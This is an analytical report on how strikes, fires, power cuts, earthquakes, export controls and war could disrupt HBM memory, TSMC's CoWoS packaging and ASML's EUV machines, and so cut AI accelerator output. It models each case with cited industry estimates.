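| Samsung strike stops all lines | 33% | 18 days, then two weeks at half speed | 1.2 | 0 |
| Power cut destroys 11% of Samsung's monthly HBM | 33% × 11% | One month's output | 0.2 | 0 |
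| Fire halves output at a site with a quarter of world HBM | 12.5% | Three months | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fire closes the same site | 25% | Six months | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Korea halts HBM exports | 82% | Six weeks | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| War stops Korean production | 82% | One year | 43 | 41 |

The zeros are optimistic because stock only helps if it is the right generation of HBM and belongs to a designer that needs it. Even if stocks average two weeks, one firm could have almost none. After one shock, designers would struggle to rebuild their stocks because the suppliers had already sold what they could make. A second strike or fire within the same year could then reduce accelerator output as soon as deliveries to the packaging lines fell short.

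### Strikes

Samsung came close to a strike in May 2026. Its unions planned an 18-day walkout from 21 May to demand that the company put 15% of operating profit into bonuses and scrap the cap on them, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung union shelves strike plan on tentative deal*.

Samsung started cutting production on 14 May, a week before the planned walkout. It reportedly put fewer new wafers into its lines, removed about 15,000 wafer storage pods from the transport systems at Pyeongtaek and shifted production toward HBM, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). Such a "warm-down" is meant to avoid a sudden stop, which can upset the temperature and pressure inside the machines and ruin the wafers. The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics union calls off strike, puts wage deal to vote* reported that the unions called off the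 walkout just over an hour before it was due to begin and put a wage deal to a vote.

Nobody therefore knows how much damage an 18-day strike would have done, and forecasts varied widely. TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) cites observers who considered a slowdown of up to 5% in memory production. They thought a complete stop very unlikely because stopping a chip fab would take coordinated action across many shifts and jobs, and because safety rules for toxic gases restrict what strikers can do. The union predicted losses of up to 30 trillion won. Analysts cited by the newspaper Chosun Ilbo estimated that 3% to 4% of world DRAM supply was at risk. If they meant quarterly supply, they were assuming that Samsung's DRAM lines would run at about half speed for the whole strike.

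The one report on the effects of a real stoppage is weak evidence. *Samsung’s union strike puts 3-4% of global DRAM supply at risk*, a Borecraft blog post, reports that a one-day action in April cut memory output by 18% on the night shift and foundry output by 58%. If those figures are right, a strike may threaten HBM more by disrupting Samsung's foundry, which makes the base dies, than by disrupting its memory production. A stockpile of finished base dies would help, and Samsung could store many in little space because they are small.

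An 18-day strike would most likely have caused almost no loss of accelerators. Samsung was prioritizing HBM over ordinary DRAM, so phone and PC makers would have borne more of the shortage.

SK hynix had its own dispute that summer. On 25 August its production workers rejected a pay deal by 25 votes out of about 15,000 because the company wanted to pay 60% of their bonuses in shares (The Korea Times, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, 2026). The bonuses were worth about 700 million won ($500,000) per employee. A revised deal passed with 57.1% of the vote in September (The Straits Times, *South Korea's SK Hynix union approves tentative wage deal with management*).

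Both disputes were about how to share the profits of the memory boom. Strikes may therefore be more likely during a shortage, when lost output does the most damage, and treating the chance of a strike as independent of market tightness in a model would be a mistake. Labour trouble could also return at Samsung, whose largest union reportedly lost its majority status in June after many members left. Fan (2026), in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, expected this to fragment future negotiations.

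### Fires and power cuts

The closest precedent for a large fire is the one at SK hynix's Wuxi plant on 4 September 2013. The plant made about half of the company's DRAM and roughly a tenth of the world's. The fire started while workers were installing equipment, and firefighters put it out within a couple of hours. Spot prices for standard DRAM rose by roughly a fifth within days. SK hynix restarted an undamaged part of the plant within the week, but did not restore full output until around the end of the year.

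Both fire cases assume that one site makes a quarter of the world's HBM. That share is a guess, because SK hynix doesn't publish the split between Icheon and Cheongju. In the first case, modeled roughly on the Wuxi fire, the site loses half its output for three months, and two weeks of stock would just about cover the loss. If the fire instead closed the site for six months, accelerator makers would lose about four and a half weeks of output even after using their stock. If new capacity doubles every nine months, as in the earlier illustration, installed compute would end those six months about 7% below its expected level.

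The Wuxi fire may make recovery look easier than it would be today. The plant made standard DRAM, so customers could buy the same kind of chip from Samsung or Micron. A chip designer that lost SK hynix's HBM would need stacks it had already qualified from other suppliers, which would have already promised their output to other customers. But a fire can't spread between sites, and SK hynix could use its remaining DRAM wafers for HBM first.

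Power cuts are more frequent and usually far less serious. In March 2018, the power failed for about half an hour at Samsung's Pyeongtaek site, then mainly a flash memory plant. Press estimates put the loss at 30,000 to 60,000 wafers, around 11% of Samsung's monthly flash output and 3.5% of the world's. Production recovered within days. Prices barely changed because flash was heading into a surplus, whereas DRAM was already in short supply at the time of the Wuxi fire. At the end of 2019, a power cut of about a minute at Hwaseong stopped some memory lines for two or three days.

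Even a short power cut can occasionally cause serious losses. After a 13-minute cut at the Yokkaichi flash plants in Japan in June 2019, the owners, Toshiba Memory and Western Digital, took until mid-July to restore normal production. Western Digital estimated its own loss at about 6 exabytes, roughly half its normal quarterly supply. The damage depends on what the machines are doing when they stop, and a power cut allows no time for the warm-down that Samsung carried out before the planned strike. A Yokkaichi-sized loss of Samsung's HBM would remove about 2 weeks of world accelerator output, ten times as much as a cut like the one at Pyeongtaek.

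HBM supply is also vulnerable at the packaging stage, after the wafer fabs. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong, which is why Bernstein uses the province's exports to track Samsung's sales. A third of the world's HBM therefore passes through one province. If the stacking lines stopped, finished DRAM dies would pile up instead of being lost, but Samsung would need spare stacking capacity to clear the backlog later.

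### Export restrictions

Government controls have already changed who gets HBM, so far in favour of American accelerator designers. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers before new American controls closed that market. Supply that would have gone to China then became available to Nvidia, Google and others. Restricting one group of buyers can therefore increase another group's output, even if it reduces world output.

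Korean controls on exports to all countries would do far more damage, but Seoul has little apparent reason to impose them. SK hynix alone made 83 trillion won in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, nearly all of it from selling memory abroad. Seoul seems more likely to slow export licensing as leverage in a trade dispute than to ban exports. Japan used that method in 2019, when it tightened controls on exports of chip chemicals to Korea.

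In the six-week case, the fabs would keep working while HBM collected in Korean warehouses. Packaging lines would use up their two weeks of stock after about two and a half weeks, then run at 18% of normal until the licences came through. The 2.9 weeks of lost accelerator production would mostly be made up later. If 16% of packaging capacity were spare, the most that the late-2025 estimates allow, TSMC would need about three and a half months to clear the backlog. Most of the effect on installed compute would disappear within half a year.

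A permanent quota would be worse in the long run, even if it were much smaller. If Korea withheld 10% of its HBM from accelerator makers, world output would be about 8% lower every quarter, with no backlog to release later. However, the withheld memory might go to Korean data centres, in which case the world would still have the accelerators, but different countries would own them.

### War on the Korean peninsula

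North Korean missiles can reach all the main South Korean memory plants, but most of North Korea's conventional artillery couldn't reach them from its side of the border. Pyeongtaek, which DW describes as the world's largest single chip manufacturing site, is about 65 km south of Seoul, and Icheon is closer.

A war could stop production without damaging a fab. Korea imports nearly all its fuel, and its chipmakers rely on foreign chemicals, machine parts and engineers. HBM is light and expensive enough to ship by air, so even a closure of Korean airspace would at first have much the same effect as the six-week export halt. A small clash need not stop production. Chip production continued in 2010 when North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island and killed four people.

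If a war removed all Korean HBM for a year, accelerator output would fall to about a fifth of its normal level, even with every fab in Taiwan undamaged. On the earlier growth assumptions, installed compute at the end of the year would be just over half its expected level. Repairs might take years if the plants burned. Replacement fabs would need new buildings, lithography machines and trained staff, and the firms with the most experience making HBM would have lost much of their workforce.

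This counts as a partial shock under the definition used so far because Taiwan's fabs would keep running, but its effects on accelerator supply would resemble those of the catastrophic fab scenario. A model whose catastrophe term covers only Taiwan would leave it out. Supply data can't show how likely such a war is, so a forecaster would have to estimate that from the politics of the Korean peninsula.

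### What could replace the missing memory

The lines that make ordinary DRAM are the largest reserve of memory capacity. If HBM used a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers and a fire destroyed a quarter of the HBM supply, replacing the loss would take only about 5% of all DRAM wafers. Samsung's changes before the strike and SK hynix's move back to ordinary DRAM in mid-2026 suggest that makers can reassign wafers fairly quickly.

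Stacking is harder to expand. Standard DRAM lines don't need the machines for making vias, thinning wafers and bonding dies, so a memory maker with plenty of wafers could still lack the equipment to turn them into HBM. Production would also take about half a year from the first new wafer. Converting standard DRAM lines to HBM can therefore add almost nothing to accelerator output in the first two quarters of a shock, but it might add a great deal by the second year if the equipment arrived in time.

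In 2026 the makers also had a financial reason not to convert to HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that HBM was selling at close to the price of ordinary DRAM. If that parity is per bit, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brought in about three times the revenue of an HBM wafer, because it held three times as many bits. HBM prices had fallen from a year earlier while ordinary DRAM prices soared, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share*. After a shock, accelerator designers would have to pay far more for HBM to reverse that incentive. They could probably afford to, given what their chips sell for, and SK hynix already expects next year's prices to reflect the higher value of HBM4.

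Micron could help make up for the loss of one site, but not of all Korean production. It has 18% of the market, so it would have to more than double its HBM output to replace a quarter of world supply. Its fabs are already busy, and it has much less capacity than its rivals. The Singapore packaging plant and the new Taiwanese site won't add supply until 2027.

Older generations of HBM are useful only in older accelerators. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, so Nvidia can't put HBM3E into a Rubin chip designed for HBM4. For now, it can keep making Blackwell chips with HBM3E instead, since HBM3E still brought in most HBM revenue in mid-2026. That option will shrink as suppliers move their lines to HBM4. SK hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026.

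Designers can also put less memory on each chip, as with a switch from the B300 to the B200. Nvidia may already be doing something similar with Rubin Ultra, a planned successor to Rubin. It has lowered the product's HBM configuration, according to the headline of a report linked in 鉅亨網's *記憶體「三國」掀變局*. A design change can save memory across a whole product generation.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, could ease an HBM shortage indirectly by selling ordinary DRAM to phone and PC makers, which would let Samsung and SK hynix use more of their own wafers for HBM. CXMT had about 9% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and is planning a second Beijing factory that would bring its capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's present level. Apple is reportedly already lobbying Washington for permission to use CXMT's memory. CXMT is still well behind in HBM, and an American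 designer would face a long qualification and serious political obstacles before using its stacks. Its ordinary DRAM would help little in a war that closed the Korean plants, but after a fire at one of them it could make converting DRAM capacity to HBM much easier.

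## Advanced packaging capacity at TSMC

A chip designer that has its logic dies and HBM still needs TSMC to package them together. TSMC's CoWoS packaging limited accelerator output before memory did, and in 2026 demand for it still exceeded TSMC's supply. But packaging lines take much less time to build than memory or logic fabs, so a disruption to them should usually be shorter.

### From interposer to finished package

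CoWoS-S, the original version, starts with a silicon wafer that will become interposers. TSMC adds through-silicon vias, like those in HBM, and prints a few layers of fine wiring on top. An interposer has no transistors, so this work needs only older lithography machines. But the interposer is larger than the area a machine can print in one exposure (the reticle limit, 26 by 33 mm), so TSMC must stitch several exposures together.

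Machines then place tested logic dies face down on the interposer wafer, with HBM stacks beside them, and tiny solder bumps connect both to the wiring. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, encases the dies in a moulding compound and grinds the top flat. It turns the wafer over, thins it until the vias show and adds larger bumps. After sawing the wafer into modules, TSMC or a partner solders each one to a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for the server's main board. Finally, the package gets a lid or stiffening frame and is tested.

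CoWoS-R, one of two newer variants, replaces the silicon interposer with layers of polymer and copper, which cost less but can't carry such fine wiring. CoWoS-L, the other, also uses these layers but adds small silicon bridges where neighbouring dies need dense connections. It suits larger packages because it doesn't need a single very large piece of silicon, which would be fragile. The research firm DIGITIMES expects CoWoS-L to be used in 54.6% of the high-end accelerators shipped in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

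### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

Designers keep adding dies and memory to each package. TSMC says it now mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages with yields above 98%, and it plans 9.5-reticle packages for 2027 and 14-reticle packages for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. The table shows how many packages of each size would fit on a 300 mm wafer, assuming square packages in straight rows and an unusable 3 mm rim. Nvidia's Blackwell is roughly the 3.3-reticle size.

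| Package size | Area of each | Packages per wafer | Total area used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 mm² | 16 | 53 reticles |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 mm² | 9 | 50 reticles |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,151 mm² | 5 | 48 reticles |

TSMC's packaging capacity is better measured in wafers than in accelerators, because accelerators vary in size. At 70,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 1.1 million accelerators of the smallest size or 630,000 of the middle size. A designer that moved from the smallest size to the middle size would need 78% more wafers to sell the same number of accelerators. With the same number of wafers, it would get 44% fewer accelerators, but the total area for dies and memory would fall by only 6%, so the computing power per wafer would hardly change.

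DIGITIMES's forecast gives a rough check on this geometry. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of 26 million accelerators in 2027 using 2.165 million wafers, or about ten accelerators per wafer. The true average would be slightly higher because some of those wafers carry server processors.

Much of the waste comes from placing square packages on a round wafer. A square panel 310 mm on a side would hold nine of the 9.5-reticle packages, 80% more than a wafer does, with only 36% more area. TSMC is developing a panel version called CoPoS and aims for pilot production in mid-2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). Volume production would follow in 2028 or 2029, so CoPoS would not help with a shock before then.

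### How much capacity TSMC has

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on estimates from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki. For 2026 and later, the figures come mostly from Taiwanese newspapers and their supply-chain contacts.

| Year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 106,000–140,000 |
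| 2027 | 200,000–227,000 |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 |

The 2026 estimates may vary widely partly because they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives just over 106,000 wafers a month, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to about 135,000 during the year, its average would be close to the lower figure, so the lower figure may be an average and the higher one a year-end level. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) puts capacity at 130,000 at the end of 2026, which is consistent with this explanation.

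TSMC puts growth in its advanced packaging capacity at more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. If capacity reaches 200,000 in 2027, it would have been no more than about 10,600 in 2022, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2023.

Forecasts have also been too low. In December 2024, the press expected 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024). The later estimate of 130,000 is 44% higher, so TSMC appears to have found substantial extra capacity within two years of needing it.

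### How short packaging was in 2026

Estimates of the 2026 shortfall run from about 10% to 30%. The lower figures refer to different points in the year. In June, according to TrendForce, investors cited by Economic Daily News put the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to shrink to 10% by the end of the year.

The 30% figure has no clear origin and deserves less weight, though a different definition of the shortage could produce a similar number. If TSMC fills 80% of orders, the shortfall is 20% of demand but 25% of capacity. Estimates may also differ in whether they include other packagers, which the same investors expected to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. That would be about 30% of the industry's total, so excluding it would make the shortage look much worse.

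Even a well-defined gap between orders and supply can overstate the number of accelerators lost, because customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much, and some of the unfilled orders may have had no HBM to go with them. SemiAnalysis argues in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that logic and memory wafers had already replaced packaging as the main limit on new computing capacity. But TSMC still described its CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported a continuing shortage in September.

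Several inputs were probably close to their limits, so a gap of 10% to 20% in packaging orders could have meant a much smaller loss of accelerators, or none if HBM ran out first. The gap still suggests that most of the spare packaging capacity that Epoch AI's shares allowed for in late 2025 had been used up, and that a loss of capacity would reduce accelerator output sooner.

The gap should narrow further in 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 CoWoS wafers a month from TSMC. If monthly capacity rises evenly from 130,000 to between 200,000 and 227,000, it will average 165,000 to 179,000 for the year, 1% to 8% below that need. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) also forecasts that the shortage will start to ease slightly by then.

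### The shortage of 2023 to early 2025

In July 2023, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts that the company could make all the AI logic dies its customers wanted but couldn't package them all. According to the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), he planned to double CoWoS capacity in 2024 and expected some relief towards the end of that year.

That September, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs. He expected the shortage to ease in a year and a half (Shilov, 2023). If packaging was the only limit, accelerator output could have been 25% higher with enough of it. That is an upper bound, since HBM or some other part might have run out first.

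TSMC then expanded faster than Wei had promised. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, capacity grew 2.6-fold during 2024 and almost doubled again in 2025. But demand grew so quickly that the expected end of the shortage kept getting later. In July 2024, Wei said that supply would stay tight through 2025 and that he hoped it would match demand in 2025 or 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Three months later, TSMC planned to double capacity in both 2024 and 2025 but still expected demand to exceed it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*.

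By the spring of 2025, almost exactly when Liu had said the packaging shortage would ease, TSMC had added enough packaging lines that HBM became the tightest constraint.

### Losing a packaging plant

By mid-2026 TSMC had five advanced packaging and test plants in Taiwan and planned two in Arizona, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*. The Taiwanese plants are spread along the west of the island from Longtan to Tainan, so a fire would hit only one. TSMC doesn't disclose how it divides CoWoS capacity among them.

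Suppose a fire at the end of 2026 destroyed a plant with a quarter of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, or 32,500 of 130,000 wafers a month. If TSMC's other sites kept expanding at the pace needed to raise the original total to 200,000 by the end of 2027, they would add about 5,800 wafers of monthly capacity each month. Total capacity would return to 130,000 in five and a half months without any repairs, but it would still be 32,500 below plan. Over the first six months, TSMC would package 22% fewer wafers than planned, and if it had no spare packaging capacity, accelerator output would fall by the same percentage.

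A fire could also destroy memory that designers can't replace. If packages spend four weeks in the plant, which is a guess, the work in progress would contain about a week of the world's supply of HBM for accelerators. Those stacks would be lost permanently, whereas TSMC could later package the ones that piled up outside the plant while its lines were down.

TSMC could soften the loss by giving the remaining lines to accelerators. Server processors now use CoWoS too, and several of them have a second packager. The benefit would depend on how much of the remaining capacity those processors were using and whether TSMC had binding contracts with their makers.

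### Two earthquakes

Earthquakes can hit several plants at once. The magnitude 7.2 Hualien earthquake that disrupted Micron's DRAM fabs struck off Taiwan's east coast on 3 April 2024. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs but had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours, and its EUV machines were not damaged. It booked a loss of about NT$3 billion ($92 million), less than 0.5% of that quarter's revenue, and expected to recover most of the lost production before the quarter ended.

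The earthquake of 21 January 2025 was weaker, at magnitude 6.4, but its epicentre was in Chiayi County, close to TSMC's large fabs in Tainan. The company lost about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million) after insurance, mostly because it had to scrap partly processed wafers. It told investors to expect revenue for the quarter near the bottom of its forecast range and left its full-year forecast unchanged.

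Neither earthquake had an obvious effect on accelerator supply. Most of the damage was to wafers, and accelerator designers were using only about an eighth of TSMC's advanced wafers. Packaging was the tighter input when each earthquake hit, so the same financial loss on the CoWoS lines would have affected accelerator supply much more.

We can't infer much from these two cases about a stronger earthquake near the plants. TSMC is putting much of its new packaging capacity in Chiayi and Tainan, closer to the 2025 epicentre and to the fabs that make the logic dies. Spare lines in the north would help if an earthquake moderately damaged the southern packaging plants. If it disabled the southern fabs as well, the loss would begin to resemble the catastrophic fab scenario.

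### Film and glass for the substrate

A shortage of substrates can also stop a CoWoS line. Specialist firms such as Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan make them, starting with a stiff core of resin and woven glass. They add each layer to both sides of the core by laminating a thin sheet of insulating film, drilling tiny holes with a laser and plating copper wiring.

By most estimates, the Japanese company Ajinomoto has more than 95% of the market for the film with its product, Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, a lack of ABF substrates limited the supply of processors for PCs and servers. The main problem was that substrate makers had too few production lines, so the shortage doesn't show what would happen if the supply of the film itself were lost.

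The glass is currently scarcer. Large packages need T-glass, a cloth that expands by only about 2.8 parts per million for each degree of warming, close to silicon's rate. When the package heats up, a substrate made with ordinary glass expands more than the chips, so it bends and can crack the solder joints. The problem is worse in larger packages.

Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* describes Japan's Nittobo as effectively the only qualified source of top-grade T-glass. It reports that Taiwanese substrate makers expected to be 10% to 20% short of T-glass in 2026, and that Nittobo's new capacity would start shipping only in 2027. The post is an AI-assisted digest of other reports, so the percentages are weak evidence. But TrendForce also lists T-glass among the materials that Nvidia secured early, and reports that delays in securing critical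 components held back Google's products.

The cloth is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost, but it has very few substitutes. If Nittobo lost a furnace and substrate makers had no qualified alternative, accelerator output could fall almost in proportion to the lost supply once stocks ran out. Glass furnaces run continuously and can need a long repair if they cool. Substrate makers could save the best cloth for accelerators and use other grades in smaller packages. The drop in accelerator output would then depend on how much top-grade cloth those smaller packages had been using.

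### Other packagers

ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and the American firm Amkor already offer packaging similar to CoWoS. They were slow to add capacity when the shortage began, partly because their margins were thin and mistakes were expensive, as Shilov explained. Customers have since taken on some of the cost. Nvidia is providing billions of dollars to expand SPIL's CoWoS capacity, according to an unnamed executive cited in NDTV's *As AI Pushes Growth Of Semiconductors, Chip Packaging Gets Competitive*.

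It is unclear how much these firms could package in an emergency. The June estimate of 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 looks too high as a measure of capacity that could fully replace TSMC's. DIGITIMES expects ASE and Amkor together to need capacity for 466,000 CoWoS-like wafers in 2027, 5.5 times as many as in 2026, which implies only about 7,000 a month in 2026. The higher estimate may include lines that perform only part of the process, such as mounting finished modules on substrates. DIGITIMES expects ASE to reach 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000 by the end of 2027.

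Much of this work will be on server processors, including AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera. It helps accelerator output indirectly, by keeping those processors off TSMC's packaging lines.

Intel's EMIB technology embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges of the dies, instead of using an interposer. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use EMIB for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use a newer version, EMIB-T, for its TPU v9 a year later. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid put EMIB-T capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027, at most a tenth of TSMC's capacity, and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

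Intel reports that EMIB-T is meeting its yield targets. TSMC CEO Wei has hinted that the company would take back customers if Intel couldn't deliver, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. EMIB would be less useful in a shortage of film or glass, because it also needs large, complex substrates.

TSMC's Arizona site makes advanced logic wafers but can't yet replace any Taiwanese packaging, so TSMC flies the wafers to Taiwan to package them. Some American supply may arrive in 2028. Amkor plans to start production at its own Arizona plant early that year, and GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States from the first half of that year. The interposers won't help if the lines that attach dies to them are in a damaged plant in Taiwan.

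A new packager also has to show that its packages last. Standard reliability tests include baking samples for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and heating and cooling them hundreds of times. If a designer has already prepared a chip for both packagers, moving production might take three to six months. Moving a CoWoS chip to EMIB would probably take more than a year, because the designer has to change the layout of the chip's connections, probably redesign the dies, and wait for the fab to make new ones. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a second packager helps in a short outage only if the designer has qualified it beforehand.

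### How quickly TSMC could rebuild

Packaging is probably the easiest of the three main inputs to rebuild. The table gives recent lead times.

| What has to be built | Time |
|---|---|
| Packaging tools for a building that is ready | Seven to nine months, compared with three to six before |
| Packaging plant in a converted factory | About 16 months |
| New logic fab | Two to three years |
| New memory fab | Several years |

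The tool figure combines an estimate of up to eight months from Tom's Hardware with one of at least seven to nine months from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The converted factory is a former display plant in Tainan that TSMC bought from Innolux in August 2024. TSMC planned to start small-scale production there by the end of 2025. The logic estimate comes from TSMC's managers, as summarised by VectorShift (2026).

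TSMC's rapid expansion would help it recover from a fire. It wouldn't have to wait eight months for every replacement tool, because it could redirect machines already on order for other plants, though this would delay those plants. It would also have partly finished buildings to put the machines in. A logic fab would be harder to replace this way because it has far more steps and needs scarcer machines, including EUV.

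Tool lead times have lengthened because the whole industry is expanding at once, and a large accident would lengthen them further. Testing may also slow the restart. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A reasonable assumption for a timeline model is that TSMC would need six to 12 months to recover from losing one plant. A shortage of top-grade glass cloth could last longer, since TSMC can't make the cloth itself and spending on packaging lines wouldn't increase the supply.

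## Losing ASML's EUV machines or their servicing

TSMC can replace most packaging tools in less than a year, but only ASML makes EUV machines. By July 2026, customers had ordered nearly all the standard models ASML could build in 2027, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of ASML's earnings call.

A halt in deliveries of EUV machines would only stop fabs from adding printing capacity, but without ASML's parts and engineers, existing machines would run for fewer hours and chip output would fall. One accident could cause both, but forecasters have to model them separately because losing servicing would take effect much sooner and could do far more damage.

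### From molten tin to a printed wafer

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser 50,000 times a second at tiny droplets of molten tin (Kearl, *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*). In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says each droplet is hit by three laser pulses. The first two spread the tin into the right shape, and the third heats it enough to give off EUV light. A curved mirror, called the collector, gathers the light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

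Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs roughly 40% of the light, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so six mirrors would leave less than 5% (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). A real machine has more than six, counting the collector and the mirrors before the mask. So little light reaches the wafer that a slightly dirty mirror or a weaker laser slows the machine.

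The mask that carries the pattern is a mirror too. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions as the machine prints one area, no larger than the reticle limit, before stepping to the next. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within about 3 nanometres.

| Part | Maker | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Cymer, which ASML owns | San Diego |
| Laser that hits the tin | Trumpf | Germany |
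| Mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Stage that moves the mask | ASML | Connecticut |
| Clamps that hold the wafer | ASML | Berlin |
| Stage that moves the wafer, final assembly | ASML | Netherlands |

Most of these parts have only one supplier, and many other firms supply the components inside them. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. The company builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which Patel says takes many months.

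Tin causes much of the wear. Hydrogen gas keeps most of the tin debris off the collector mirror, but the mirror gradually loses reflectivity until engineers have to replace it. The droplet generator needs new tin, and its nozzle can clog. Laser parts, vacuum pumps and wafer clamps also wear out, as does the pellicle, a thin film that protects the mask from dust. The parts around the tin typically last weeks or months, depending on the model and how hard the fab runs it, but the whole machine can work for well over a decade.

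ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so the supply of spares depends partly on fabs being able to send worn parts back for repair. ASML's income from services and upgrades also gives some idea of how much support the machines need. It rose 26% to €8.2 billion in 2025, according to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*. But that total covers DUV machines and optional upgrades too, so we can't use it to work out how quickly EUV machines would fail without support.

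### How many machines a gigawatt of chips needs

AI companies often measure data centres by the power they draw. Patel uses this unit to estimate how many EUV machines it takes to make a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's Rubin chips in a year:

machines needed = EUV passes per gigawatt ÷ EUV passes per machine per year

On Patel's numbers, a gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The 5 nm and DRAM wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

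Patel assumes a machine prints 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. That gives 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9, or about 590,000 passes a year. Dividing 2 million passes by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

At $300 million to $400 million each, those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. AI companies could therefore pay far more for lithography if that would get them more of it. The machines may be a little cheaper, since ASML sold 17 of them for $4.59 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

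The least reliable number in the estimate is the assumed speed of 75 wafers an hour per machine. ASML rates its current model, the NXE:3800E, at 230 and the previous one at 160. Real fabs print more slowly because difficult layers need more light than ASML's rating assumes, and some of their machines are older. Even so, 75 could be too low. At 120 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about two machines.

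An error in that speed would change how many gigawatts of chips the world can make, but not the share of the fleet lost in a shock. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines by 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they printed nothing else. At 120 wafers an hour, the same fleet could print about 330 gigawatts a year. His ceiling is therefore a rough guide, and the percentages deserve more weight.

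### Checking the fleet against ASML's reports

In March 2026, Patel estimated that the world had 250 to 300 EUV machines and would get about 70 more that year. Without those 70, the fleet at the end of the year would have been 19% to 22% smaller than expected.

ASML's own numbers are close to his for the first two years, then higher.

| Year | Patel's deliveries | ASML's standard EUV machines |
|---|---|---|
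| 2025 | – | 44 shipped |
| 2026 | About 70 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | About 110, under study |
| 2030 | A little over 100 | – |

The ASML column leaves out its newer high-NA machines, which can print finer lines but which few fabs use in production yet. This omission may explain some of the difference in 2026. ASML (2026) announced the planned 30% increase for 2027 and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware reports that by October ASML expected even this to fall short of demand and was looking for ways to build more in 2028.

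ASML may therefore pass 100 machines a year about two years before Patel expected. He stressed how slowly its suppliers expand, but ASML says it can reach 110 by using its existing clean rooms better. The 2028 figure is only a possibility, and building more machines would require more mirrors and lasers from the same few suppliers.

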